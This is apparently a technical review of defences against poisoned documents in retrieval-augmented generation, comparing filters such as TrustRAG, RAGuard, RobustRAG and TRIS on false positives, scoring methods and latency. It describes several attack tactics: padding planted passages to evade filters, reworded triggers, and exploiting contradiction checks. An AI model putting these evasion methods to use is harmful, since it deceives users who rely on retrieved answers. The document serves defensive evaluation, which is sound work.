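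Leaving out a genuine amendment did not measurably reduce accuracy in a test of 20 questions, because the amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases. It came through the descriptions in a graph of entities and relations that the system had built from its documents. Planted text reached the model the same way, so a source filter has to act before the system indexes a document, or track the document's content through every later stage.

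A reliable record of who submitted a document doesn't show that the document is true. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) notes that RAGShield, which checks provenance when documents enter a collection, wasn't enough to stop an insider with a valid key.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a claimed update is traceable and valid for its date, but they did not build such a check. A date in the passage can't verify the update, because the attacker can write any date. The system would need a trustworthy publication record and evidence that the event took place.

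A verifier could also check whether the fact can change. Against AstuteRAG on NQ, PURPOSE succeeded on 40% of questions about fixed facts and 34% of questions about facts that change over time. Refusing updates to fixed facts might block many of the attacks on them, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The rule would also need exceptions, because new evidence can correct a historical date or a scientific measurement.

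None of these attack studies tested a verifier that searches an independent source. The nearest evidence is the CorruptRAG experiment that added five correct passages, after which the attack still succeeded 74% to 81% of the time. A search that only returns more documents with the old answer may fail in the same way. Searching for the claimed event should work better, because a real decision by an astronomical union would normally leave an official record and an invented one would not.

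Using several verifiers did not give reliable protection in either TriShieldRAG's three-model vote or MADAM-RAG's debate. RobustRAG's better results come from separating the documents, not from adding models. Additional verifiers with similar training cutoffs would probably all lack the same facts, such as how many moons astronomers recognised in 2025.

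## What do stricter filters and checks cost in correct answers?

Making a filter stricter to catch more poisoned documents also removes more genuine ones, some of which contain the answer. How many correct answers are lost depends on how many documents an answer needs and how many others repeat the same facts. Most evaluations don't measure this loss directly. They report the attack success rate, which falls whether the system answers correctly, gives a wrong answer other than the attacker's, or declines to answer.

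### From a lost document to a lost answer

Suppose the retriever returns ten legitimate documents for a question and the filter has a false-positive rate of 10%. The filter removes one legitimate document per question on average. If only one of the ten contains the answer, the system loses it on 10% of questions. If the answer combines facts from two documents, as HotpotQA answers usually do, the filter keeps both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the system loses part of the evidence on 19% of questions. Repetition reduces the loss, because if three documents each contain the whole answer, the filter removes all three on only one question in 1,000.

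This arithmetic assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. But a filter that discards groups of similar documents can remove all three copies together, because documents that give the same answer often resemble one another.

### Measured false-positive rates

The table shows how often each filter removed genuine documents in Kumar and Sahaym's tests on four collections, with standard PoisonedRAG passages present. Their contradiction filter is a version of the method in ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another.

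| Filter | General (NQ) | Medical | Financial | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Duplicate filter | 0.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| RAGDefender | 2.5% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| RAGuard | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 15.4% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 14.9% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 14.7% | 24.4% |
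| Contradiction filter | 45.8% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 42.0% |

TrustRAG's performance differs widely between collections, which its average doesn't show. On financial documents, it missed only 0.9% of the poisoned documents but removed two thirds of the genuine ones. For a question that needs two genuine documents, it would keep both only 11% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Kumar and Sahaym call a filter that misses nothing but blocks more than half of the genuine documents "a closed door, not a detector", and TrustRAG comes close to that on financial documents.

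TrustRAG probably removes genuine financial reports because it discards passages whose similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, and these reports repeat the same tables and phrases. The duplicate filter, which also looks for near-copies, removed 15% of genuine financial documents and almost none elsewhere. An operator who tested TrustRAG only on medical abstracts would have seen a false-positive rate of 1.4% and not known that the rate was higher for financial reports.

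The contradiction filter removed 42% of the genuine documents but only about 8% of the poison, which is worse than discarding documents at random. Half of the ten candidates could be planted passages, and because these agree with one another, they can form the largest consistent group. This result is weak evidence about ReliabilityRAG as Shen and colleagues published it, because their system compares the answers a model gives from each document, while the version tested here appears to compare the documents themselves. Their guarantee also requires planted documents to be in the minority.

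A filter can also miss the rate its designers aimed for. DRS was designed to remove 1% of genuine documents but removed 10%. RAGuard's tests were designed to flag at most 10%, and the actual rate stayed close to that.

An attacker can also raise a filter's false-positive rate. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted medical passages with ordinary prose, RAGDefender's false-positive rate rose from 5.5% to 59.9%, and it missed 40.5% of the planted passages. The rate may also be different when there is no attack. RAGDefender always treats one of its two clusters as poisoned, so it will usually remove documents even when none are planted. The table doesn't show how often this happens, because every test in it included poisoned documents.

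Even an accurate false-positive rate may not reflect how much a filter harms answers. In the earlier test of TrustRAG's released code, planted passages usually filled the top five, so the filter returned no passages on 84 of 100 questions and left the answering model with nothing to read. Only about 21 genuine passages reached the filter across all 100 questions, and it removed two, for a false-positive rate of 9.5%.

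### What moving the threshold buys

Several of these filters score each document, so an operator can adjust the threshold to miss fewer poisoned documents but remove more genuine ones, or the reverse. Kumar and Sahaym report each filter's errors at its normal threshold and at one that removes exactly 5% of genuine documents.

| Filter and collection | False-positive rate, normal threshold | Miss rate, normal threshold | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
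|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, NQ | 6.5% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, financial | 10.4% | 14.6% | 30.9% |
| RAGuard, legal | 10.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity filter, NQ | 0.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Perplexity filter, legal | 0% | 55.1% | 39.2% |

On legal documents, RAGuard's operator could halve the false-positive rate while raising the miss rate by less than one point. The same change on financial documents would double the miss rate. On NQ, the perplexity filter catches no poisoned documents at its normal threshold, but accepting ten times as many false positives would let it catch a fifth of them.

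When an attacker plants several passages for one question, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is higher than the miss rate for a single document. If RAGuard's misses on financial documents were independent, at least one of five planted passages would get through on 55% of questions at the normal threshold and on 84% at the stricter limit on false positives.

A single planted passage that gets past a filter can be enough to produce the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong took the questions on which five planted passages had produced that answer, then gave the model each passage by itself. At least one passage produced the answer alone on all 96 HotpotQA questions and on 91 of 92 NQ questions. The model had no genuine documents to read in these tests, which is also the case when a filter removes four planted passages from a fully poisoned top five and nothing replaces them.

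Most questions in ordinary use are not under attack, so most of the passages a filter removes may be genuine. Suppose each question has ten candidate passages, and attackers target one question in 100 by planting five of its ten. At RAGuard's normal threshold for financial documents, the filter would remove about four planted passages and roughly 100 genuine ones per 100 questions. At a 5% false-positive rate, it would remove three or four planted passages and about 50 genuine ones.

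The harm-based threshold described earlier, τ = 1/(1 + ρ), is one way to balance misses against false positives. Kumar and Sahaym tried it with their learned scorer on padded legal passages. Compared with a threshold of 0.5, it cut the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. Their measure of total harm fell by 38%.

Applied to the perplexity filter's scores in that collection, the same rule cut the measured harm by 93%, but only by blocking more than half of the genuine documents. The harm formula gives every blocked document the same weight, whether nine others say the same thing or it was the only source of the answer.

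### RobustRAG's threshold

RobustRAG doesn't remove documents, but the threshold in its keyword method can also lose correct answers. A high threshold keeps out the attacker's keyword, but also the correct one when few documents mention it.

In the main comparison by Bin Munir and colleagues, RobustRAG had the lowest attack success rate on HotpotQA, at 1%, but answered only 5% of questions correctly with poison present. It gave neither the attacker's answer nor the right one on about 94% of questions. The researchers suspected that this setting was unfair to RobustRAG and reran it with different thresholds on 30 questions per dataset. In the table, α is the share of answers that must contain a keyword, and accuracy is measured with poison present.

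| Setting | NQ, attack success | NQ, accuracy | HotpotQA, attack success | HotpotQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, as in the main comparison | 16.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| α = 0.1 | 10.0% | 36.7% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 6.7% | 36.7% | 3.3% | 66.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 60.0% |

Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 stopped no further attacks and reduced the number of correct answers by four on NQ and two on HotpotQA. We would expect this if a threshold of 0.2 were already strict enough, but a difference of four answers in 30 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26).

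The rerun also contradicts the main comparison. With the majority rule on HotpotQA, accuracy was 5% on 100 questions and 53% on 30, a gap far too large to be chance. Bin Munir and colleagues could not reconcile the two results and base no claim on the 5%. Both tests used a simplified version of RobustRAG that picks out keywords with a text-matching rule instead of a language model. The sweep therefore supports only the conclusion that one badly chosen setting can make this kind of defence look much worse than it is. At α = 0.2, the simplified RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate and higher accuracy on HotpotQA than TRIS, which had a 14% attack success rate and 58% accuracy in the main comparison.

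### Accuracy with and without an attack

For TRIS, the closest available measure of correct answers lost is the gap between the undefended system without poison and TRIS under attack. The table uses the standard attack and 100 questions per dataset. The last two columns count the remaining questions, assuming no response contained both the correct answer and the attacker's.

| Dataset | Correct, no poison, no defence | Correct, poison and TRIS | Attacker's answer, poison and TRIS | Neither, no poison | Neither, poison and TRIS |
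|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 76 | 74 | 3 | 24 | 23 |
| HotpotQA | 74 | 58 | 14 | 26 | 28 |
| MS MARCO | 82 | 76 | 4 | 18 | 20 |

TRIS recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. With poisoned documents and no defence, the system answered 33% of questions correctly on NQ, 13% on HotpotQA and 32% on MS MARCO.

Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the 16-point gap on HotpotQA to Layer 3, which they say removes genuine documents that two-step questions need. But successful attacks seem to explain most of the gap, since the system gave the attacker's answer to 14 questions and other failures rose by only two. Layer 3 also didn't run on every question in this configuration. Over-filtering could still have contributed indirectly, by removing genuine passages that would have outweighed the remaining poisoned ones.

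Running TRIS on questions with no poison in the collection would directly measure how many correct answers it loses, but the paper has no such test. In the NQ test with reworded poison, the grouping step removed at least 27% of the genuine documents, and nothing suggests that it would keep many more of them without the poison.

When Mohanty and colleagues ran their full system without poison, Ring 3 discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 NQ questions, more often than in any other condition. They traced this to the vote, which counted the three models as disagreeing when they phrased the same fact differently.

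Mohanty and colleagues also blame these discards for the two questions on which the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, but they don't show that the two were among the 11. They don't report how many of the 11 the system still answered correctly, so the discards could have lowered accuracy by anywhere from 0 to 11 points.

### Answers prevented and answers introduced

A defence can also create wrong answers on questions the attack had failed to change. An overall success rate hides these new failures because it shows only the net change after counting the failures the defence prevented. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong proposed recording four responses to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Everything else stays the same, including the attacker's chosen answer and the model.

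The tests used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ, with five retrieved passages and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answering. The defences were a keyword method adapted from RobustRAG, TrustRAG's filter combined with its conflict-resolution step, and an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. The table shows how many HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer when TrustRAG was used.

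| Retrieved passages | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 17 | 29 |
| One planted passage | 60 | 60 |

The attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without TrustRAG, because TrustRAG removed it from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. Counting only the removals would suggest that TrustRAG stopped a third of the attacks. With five planted passages, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 65 responses and introduced it into one, so the count fell from 96 to 32.

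Dahal and Xiong summarise the four conditions with three quantities:

- N is the number prevented minus the number introduced. Here it is 20 − 20 = 0.
- H is the increase that the defence causes when there is no poison. Here it is 29 − 17 = 12.
- Γ = N + H is the reduction in the attack's effect, measured against the responses without poison. Here it is 12.

Γ is positive here only because TrustRAG made the poison-free responses worse by the same measure, which narrowed the difference between the two rows, so the positive value isn't evidence of protection. The researchers therefore recommend reporting all three figures beside the raw rate. The 95% confidence interval for N runs from −12 to 13, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

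Another problem is that the 17 responses in the first cell contained the attacker's answer before the attacker had planted anything. HotpotQA often asks which of two named things is older or larger, so a good response may name both. The test also accepts the attacker's answer inside a longer word, so if that answer were "no", "I don't know" would count as a successful attack. Such accidental matches are more likely in long responses, and TrustRAG's were long, with a median of about 170 words on a separate set of questions.

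### Mentioning the false answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changes to find out how many were real. TrustRAG had prevented 16 of the 20 attacks it appeared to prevent, but had introduced only six of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14 of those, the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it, as in "One passage names Mount Kenya, but the highest mountain is Kilimanjaro."

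They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each saved response endorsed the attacker's answer, without showing it which defence had produced the response. Each cell in the table gives two counts out of 100, first by string matching and then by the judge.

| Test | No defence | Keyword method | Cautious prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted passage | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
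| HotpotQA, five planted passages | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
| NQ, one planted passage | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
| NQ, five planted passages | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

The first row includes the earlier TrustRAG result, where endorsements fell from 35 to 11. That 24-point drop is larger than the ten expected from the hand check (16 prevented minus six introduced). Most of the rest probably comes from the 40 questions where the false answer appeared both times, first as the model's answer and then as a claim it rejected.

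The choice of scoring also changes which defence looks better. On NQ with one planted passage, the keyword method does better than TrustRAG under string matching (42 to 46, where lower is better) but worse under the judge's scoring (20 to 7). The judge's verdict was uncertain for 13 of the keyword method's responses and 11 of TrustRAG's, but TrustRAG would still score better if all of its uncertain responses were endorsements and none of the keyword method's were.

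With one planted passage, the cautious prompt backfired under both scoring methods. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on NQ. The study doesn't establish why.

In a check of 100 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 for which it gave a definite verdict on endorsement. It was uncertain about another 26. Software errors can matter more than the judge's errors. An early version of the test saved only the first line of each response from the keyword method. Restoring the full responses raised the method's string-matching counts on HotpotQA from 23 to 60 with one planted passage, and from 26 to 91 with five.

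These were also adapted versions of the defences. If the keyword method kept RobustRAG's default threshold, its filter would have removed nothing with only five passages, which would help explain its weak results.

### Refusing to answer

Dahal and Xiong set the refusal detectors described earlier to decline about 1% of questions when no poison was present. The table shows how often the score-gap detector stopped a response containing the attacker's answer.

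| Model and dataset | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 78 of 80 | 0 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 38 of 72 | 1 of 98 |

The failure with five planted passages persisted when the researchers gave all passages the same length limit and when they replaced the dot product with cosine similarity.

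Even with thresholds set to refuse 20% of ordinary questions, no detector stopped more than four of the 96 attacks on HotpotQA. One detector, based on the lowest score in the set, ranked every fully poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing its rule would have caught all the fully poisoned sets, but Dahal and Xiong chose not to because that would have tuned the detector to an attack they had already seen.

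Even the 59 successes against one planted passage added no correct answers, since the system stopped each attack by refusing to answer.

### False answers that need a genuine document

Some poisoned documents work only in combination with genuine evidence. In the Sydney Opera House example, the article that names the wrong architect leads to the false answer only when combined with that architect's birthplace, which a genuine passage could supply.

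Dahal and Xiong tried 311 such cases on HotpotQA. The attacker's answer appeared in 27 responses, but only seven of those required both passages. TrustRAG stopped six of the seven. It also introduced the attacker's answer into 20 other responses, and the total, counted by string matching, rose from 27 to 37. Dahal and Xiong didn't have the judge rescore this test, and many of the 20 may only mention the answer.

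### The unresolved cost for ordinary questions

The most useful figure for an operator would be the number of ordinary questions a system still answers correctly with each defence. Dahal and Xiong tried but failed to measure this using 200 further questions from each dataset, with no poisoned documents.

| Dataset and system | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, no defence | 87 | 33 | 80 |
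| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 29 | 24 | 147 |
| NQ, no defence | 92 | 42 | 66 |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 45 | 16 | 139 |

TrustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA could be between 15% and 88%, depending on how the uncertain responses are counted. The judge was also less reliable on this task, agreeing with human reviewers on only 50 of 68 definite verdicts. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer would have been worse, because TrustRAG's long explanations would fail even when they were right. These results neither support nor contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that TrustRAG improves accuracy on NQ questions when no documents are poisoned.

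### What this means for rates based on string matching

Bin Munir and colleagues measured both attack success and accuracy by string matching. A response that weighs the correct answer against the false one can therefore count as both accurate and a successful attack. Even a response that endorses the false answer counts as accurate if it mentions the correct one first, so the accuracy figures can't be used to correct the attack success rates.

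Attack success rates are harder to interpret when they are high, because a response can contain the attacker's answer without endorsing it. When TRIS has a rate of 3%, at most 3% of its responses contain that answer in the expected wording, so few can endorse it unless they word it differently. For undefended systems, string matching gave higher attack success rates than human or model judgement did, by five points with GPT-4 and five planted passages on NQ, and by 25 points with Llama 3 and one planted passage on HotpotQA. The TRIS tests are closer to the HotpotQA case because they gave GPT-3.5-turbo both planted and genuine passages, so it could mention both claims.

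Comparisons between versions of TRIS should be distorted less than comparisons with other defences, because TRIS removes documents without asking the answering model to discuss them. TrustRAG's self-assessment does ask the model to discuss them, so its true advantage over TRIS in the 30-question test with reworded triggers could be larger than the measured difference (20% for TrustRAG, 27% for TRIS).

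Layer 3 could also weaken reworded triggers more than the drop from 32% to 15% on NQ suggests, because it left fewer planted passages for the model to read. In Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA tests without a defense, 80% of the responses that contained the attacker's answer endorsed it when there were five planted passages, but only 58% did when there was one. If TRIS follows the same pattern, a larger share of the remaining 15% than of the original 32% only mention the attacker's answer. However, Dahal and Xiong's NQ results don't show this pattern, since 64% endorsed the answer with five planted passages and 66% with one.

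## How much time does checking add, and can it be used selectively?

The two surface filters in TRIS add about 0.02 seconds to each question, and the verifier in Layer 3 adds 16 to 19 seconds. An operator can shorten that wait by running the checks in parallel, using a smaller verifier, or checking only some questions. Checking only some questions gives little protection if the system chooses them with a filter that the attacker has already evaded.

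### Where the time goes in TRIS

Bin Munir and colleagues measured about 13 milliseconds per question for grouping (Layer 1) and 8 for the overlap filter (Layer 2). Answering a question with both running takes about 0.35 seconds, so the filters account for no more than 6% of that time. Layer 3 took 16 to 19 seconds in the tests with reworded triggers and live retrieval.

Most of that delay comes from the number of documents. In those tests, the first two layers removed an average of 17.06 of the 50 retrieved documents on NQ and 14.62 on HotpotQA, which left about 33 and 35 for the verifier to check. The delay is roughly half a second per document, which is consistent with the system sending one request per document and waiting for each reply before sending the next.

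If so, parallel requests would cut the wait sharply. The verifier must first give its own answer, but it could then judge all 33 documents at once, so the whole check might take one or two seconds. This is an inference from the design, since Bin Munir and colleagues did not time a parallel version. The saving would depend on the slowest reply. If one call in 100 took five seconds, at least one of the 33 would take that long on 28% of questions (1 − 0.99³³ = 0.28). A time limit would prevent such waits, but TRIS keeps any document whose check fails, so each late verdict would let a document through unchecked.

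Sending the verifier's requests in parallel does not reduce computation. The verifier still makes 33 calls per question, so a service that answers a million questions a day would need 33 million extra calls a day.

### Timings that don't fit together

The layer-by-layer test on NQ gives very different speeds for the same operation. The times in the table exclude retrieval and the final answer. The document counts are estimates that assume Layer 1 removes as many documents as it did in the live test.

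| Layers in use | Added time | Documents left for Layer 3 | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 alone | 2.9 s | 50 | 59 ms |
| Layers 1 and 3 | 2.3 s | about 33 | 69 ms |
| Layers 2 and 3 | 0.15 s | about 45 | 3 ms |
| All three | 15.2 s | about 30 | 0.5 s |

Three milliseconds is too short for a call to a commercial model over the internet, which supports the earlier explanation that calls failed or replies were cached. Parallel calls could also explain the first two rows. Only the last row agrees with the live measurement. In their discussion of limitations, Bin Munir and colleagues say Layer 3 adds 2.9 seconds, but an operator who sends requests one at a time should plan for the higher figure.

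### Calls and waiting time in other designs

In the TRIS comparison, RobustRAG, which answers from each document separately, needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS with only its first two layers needed one. Bin Munir and colleagues describe this as a roughly 36-fold reduction, but they add that Layer 3 brings TRIS back to the same range.

TriShieldRAG makes at most six calls, three for each of its two possible votes. The calls within a vote don't depend on one another, so running them in parallel could make six calls take about as long as two. Mohanty and colleagues compare this with Cordon-MAS, a design in which one model extracts claims from the documents, another cross-checks them, and the model that writes the answer never sees the original text. Cordon-MAS needs only three or four calls, but each has to wait for the one before, so it could be slower than TriShieldRAG.

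Checking a finished answer also always adds time, because the check can't start until the answer exists. The biomedical search engine *VerifAI* (2026), which compares every claim in its answer with the retrieved evidence, has this delay even though it can check the claims in parallel.

Calls also differ in how much the model has to read. *RAGuard* (2026), a different defence from the RAGuard filter discussed earlier, measures how much the answer changes when it leaves out each document in turn. With k documents, this takes k + 1 calls, or six at a depth of five and 11 at a depth of ten. The first call reads all k documents and the others read k − 1 each, so the model reads

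k + k(k − 1) = k²

documents in total. At a depth of ten, that is 100, compared with ten for a verifier that reads each document once. The developers acknowledge that the delay may be prohibitive where speed is critical.

The answering model affects the time as much as the defence does. Kim and colleagues ran RobustRAG on NQ with six models. It took 9.6 seconds on average, from 2.3 with Gemini to 23.4 with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that RAGDefender, at 0.77 seconds, is 12 times faster. However, RAGDefender took between 0.76 and 0.78 seconds with every model, so its time probably doesn't include writing the answer, while RobustRAG's does. If so, the ratio for a complete response would be smaller.

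Avoiding extra model calls doesn't guarantee a quick response either. GuardRAG filters documents by their embeddings alone, yet Jiao and colleagues report 7.7 seconds per question on two consumer graphics cards. It mainly reduces the amount of text processed. The heaviest of the three defences they compared it with used 4.9 times as many tokens.

### Negligible on one machine, seven seconds on another

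Shen and colleagues describe the delay from ReliabilityRAG as negligible, while Kumar and Sahaym measured 7.3 seconds for their version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check. Both results can be right, because the machines and the work were very different.

The table gives the median times in seconds that Shen and colleagues measured for 100 RealtimeQA questions on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With 50 documents, the system answers from 20 small samples instead of from each document.

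| Documents and model | No defence | ReliabilityRAG | Separate answers | Contradiction check | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 10, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 50, Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 50, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Shen and colleagues argue that less than a second hardly matters when a system goes on to spend seconds or minutes reasoning about the documents. That is fair for such systems, but a simple question-answering system takes between 3.6 and 6.1 times as long to respond, and with Mistral-7B and 50 documents the added time is slightly over a second. They identify the separate answers as the main source of added time, but with 50 documents the listed steps add up to only half of the total or less. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but a gap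 that large suggests overhead that the table leaves out.

Kumar and Sahaym used a desktop computer with no graphics processor. These are their mean times for ten documents per question:

| Filter | Time per question |
|---|---|
| Contradiction filter | 7.3 s |
| Perplexity filter | 0.50 s |
| RAGuard | 0.49 s |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.13 s |
| RAGDefender | 0.02 s |
| Duplicate filter | under 0.001 s |

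The contradiction filter took 7.3 seconds to check the 45 pairs formed by ten documents, or about 0.16 seconds per pair. It appears to compare whole documents, which takes longer than comparing short answers, as ReliabilityRAG does. ReliabilityRAG also has fewer pairs to compare because it first drops documents that don't answer the question. If three documents remain, there are only three pairs. The 7.3 seconds don't appear to include generating the separate answers, which would be the slowest part of the published method on a machine like this.

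The same caution applies to RAGuard. Cheng and colleagues report "only a slight computational overhead", but on the desktop processor the filter took half a second to run a language model over ten passages, and the original version checks 15 passages. RAGDefender was faster in Kumar and Sahaym's tests than in its developers' (0.02 seconds versus 0.77), probably because Kumar and Sahaym used a much smaller embedding model.

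### Checking only some questions

By default, TRIS runs Layer 3 only when Layers 1 and 2 disagree, which happened on 21% of HotpotQA questions. Taking 17.5 seconds as the middle of the measured range, the mean response time is

0.35 + 0.21 × 17.5 ≈ 4.0 seconds

compared with almost 18 seconds for constant checking. No user would actually wait four seconds, though. About four in five would wait 0.35 seconds, which is also the median, and the rest would wait about 18. An operator who monitored only the median would see no slowdown at all.

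The trouble is that the decision to check depends on Layer 2, which reworded triggers evade. Bin Munir and colleagues don't define disagreement precisely, and the obvious definitions both cause difficulties when the attacker rewords the question:

- If the layers disagree whenever Layer 1 drops a document that Layer 2 would keep, Layer 3 would run on nearly every question, because Layer 1 drops about 17 documents per NQ question and Layer 2 flags almost none. This would save no time.
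- If they disagree only when Layer 2 flags a document that Layer 1 kept, Layer 3 would almost never run on NQ. Layer 2 removed one document across 100 NQ questions and 15 across 100 HotpotQA questions, so Layer 3 could run on at most 1% and 15% of them.

The reported 21% fits neither definition, so it may come from another rule or another set of passages.

Even checking 21% of questions would give up most of the protection. In the NQ test, where every question was under attack, running Layer 3 on a random 21% of questions would lower the attack success rate from 32% to about 28%, compared with the 15% measured with constant checking. Bin Munir and colleagues say that selective checking recovers most of the benefit, but for reworded triggers they report results only with Layer 3 off or always on. Their other recommendation, to check constantly where operators expect such triggers, is safer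 given their data.

An attacker could also exploit the rule by planting copied questions that make the layers disagree on many harmless questions. Even if the filters removed every planted passage, each of those questions would still take 18 seconds and more than 30 extra calls.

*RAGuard* (2026) also suggests checking when the stakes are high or when the model's confidence is low. Low confidence is a poor signal of poisoning. In the TriShieldRAG tests, the three models agreed most strongly when all five documents were planted, so a check run only when confidence is low would miss the worst cases. The stakes depend on the question and the user, which the attacker does not control. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, could check every question about doses and none about opening hours.

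An operator could also check a random 5% of questions after answering them, so no user would wait longer. A poisoned question asked 60 times would then have a 95% chance of being checked at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This would not protect the first people who asked, but it could lead the operator to the planted documents.

The same paper proposes stopping the check early once one document's score is well above the threshold. This shortens the check only when a document looks suspicious. Most questions are not under attack and would still need every call.

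### Smaller verifiers

Bin Munir and colleagues call a smaller, specialised verifier the obvious next step. Si and colleagues suggest the same for SeCon-RAG, whose several model calls also slow it down. Small models can be fast enough, but their accuracy depends heavily on what they check.

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model to read a question together with its retrieved text and classify the pair as safe, suspicious or malicious. A 35-billion-parameter model generated the training examples, and the small model learned only from those whose labels a second large model confirmed. The small model caught 99.4% of planted instructions with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Checking a single request took 293 to 404 milliseconds, depending on the software, mostly because the model writes a short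 explanation before its verdict. In batches of 32, checking took an average of 37 milliseconds per item.

The same model flagged only two of 300 PoisonedRAG passages, which contain false facts. It had caught 14.3% before the training, so specialising in instructions made it worse at detecting false facts. Rai treats these as outside the detector's purpose and recommends a separate factual check.

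Small models do better at factual checks when they can read evidence instead of relying on memory. *ClaimCheck* (2025), which verifies claims by searching the web, reached 76.4% accuracy with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o with web search. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks whether cited papers support the statements that cite them. On 100 test cases, small models were right 59% to 65% of the time, and a larger, more expensive model was right 72% or 73% of the time. With so few cases, the gap between the best small model and the larger one could be due to chance.

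A small verifier may also reject too many valid claims. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks factual claims in peer reviews, compared its original verifier with MiniCheck, a family of small models trained to judge whether a document supports a claim. Excluding claims that something was missing from a manuscript, MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version gave 25.5% of the claims a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for the original verifier. A RAG filter that dropped documents on the same basis might also discard more genuine ones.

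This suggests splitting Layer 3's work between two models. Only the first step, in which the verifier answers without documents, requires broad knowledge. A large model could do that step once, and a small one could compare each document with the answer. If the small model were as fast as Rai's is when run in batches, 33 comparisons would take about 1.2 seconds, and the whole check would take perhaps 1.7 seconds. None of these papers tested such a split, so its accuracy is unknown.

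Tests of ReliabilityRAG give some idea of how accurate the comparisons need to be. Shen and colleagues reversed a random share of its contradiction verdicts while one planted instruction ranked first among ten documents. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 68% to 65% with a tenth reversed, 64% with three tenths, and 55% with half. Reversing half makes the verdicts random, yet accuracy was still above the undefended system's 49%. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than detecting contradictions, perhaps from dropping documents that don't answer the question.

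Random errors are easier to tolerate than errors an attacker chooses. The contradiction model rarely flags a conflict between a correct answer and one that lists both the correct and false answers as possibilities. In a test with 50 documents, planted text that exploited this got into the final selection on 72% of questions when it ranked first, up from 61%. Accuracy did not fall, because the answering model often gave the correct answer. Shen and colleagues also warn that using a smaller model to generate the separate answers might miss subtler attacks.

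### If prices fall

Lower prices would make checking cheaper but not necessarily faster. If the price of a call fell tenfold each year, for example, then in about 18 months 33 calls would cost as much as one call does today (log 33 / log 10 = 1.52 years). An operator who rejects constant checking because of its price should recalculate whenever prices fall.

Lower prices, however, wouldn't change the cost of checking relative to answering. If both use the same model, a system with 33 extra calls will still cost many times as much as one without them. Even if the calls were free, running them one after another at half a second each would add 16 seconds.

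### Which delays are tolerable

A check on retrieved documents delays the first word of the answer. Many assistants display an answer as the model writes it, which makes a slow response feel faster, but they can't start displaying it until the check has finished. The sources don't measure how long users will wait, so the following limits are a matter of judgement.

Grouping, overlap and duplicate filters take so little time that they suit any system, including live search. ReliabilityRAG on a data-centre processor and Rai's detector add 0.3 to 1 second, which should be acceptable in a chat assistant but may be too long for a voice assistant. Rai's target for interactive use was under 100 milliseconds. Most of the delays measured for RobustRAG were 2 to 10 seconds, which suits research tools that already spend that long on an answer.

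Bin Munir and colleagues consider about 15 seconds acceptable for high-risk questions but not for high-volume search. A lawyer checking a filing deadline might accept that wait, and it wouldn't matter for reports prepared overnight. The delay is harder to accept in AI agents that search repeatedly during one task. If an agent made 20 searches and ran Layer 3 sequentially after each, the checks alone would take almost six minutes.
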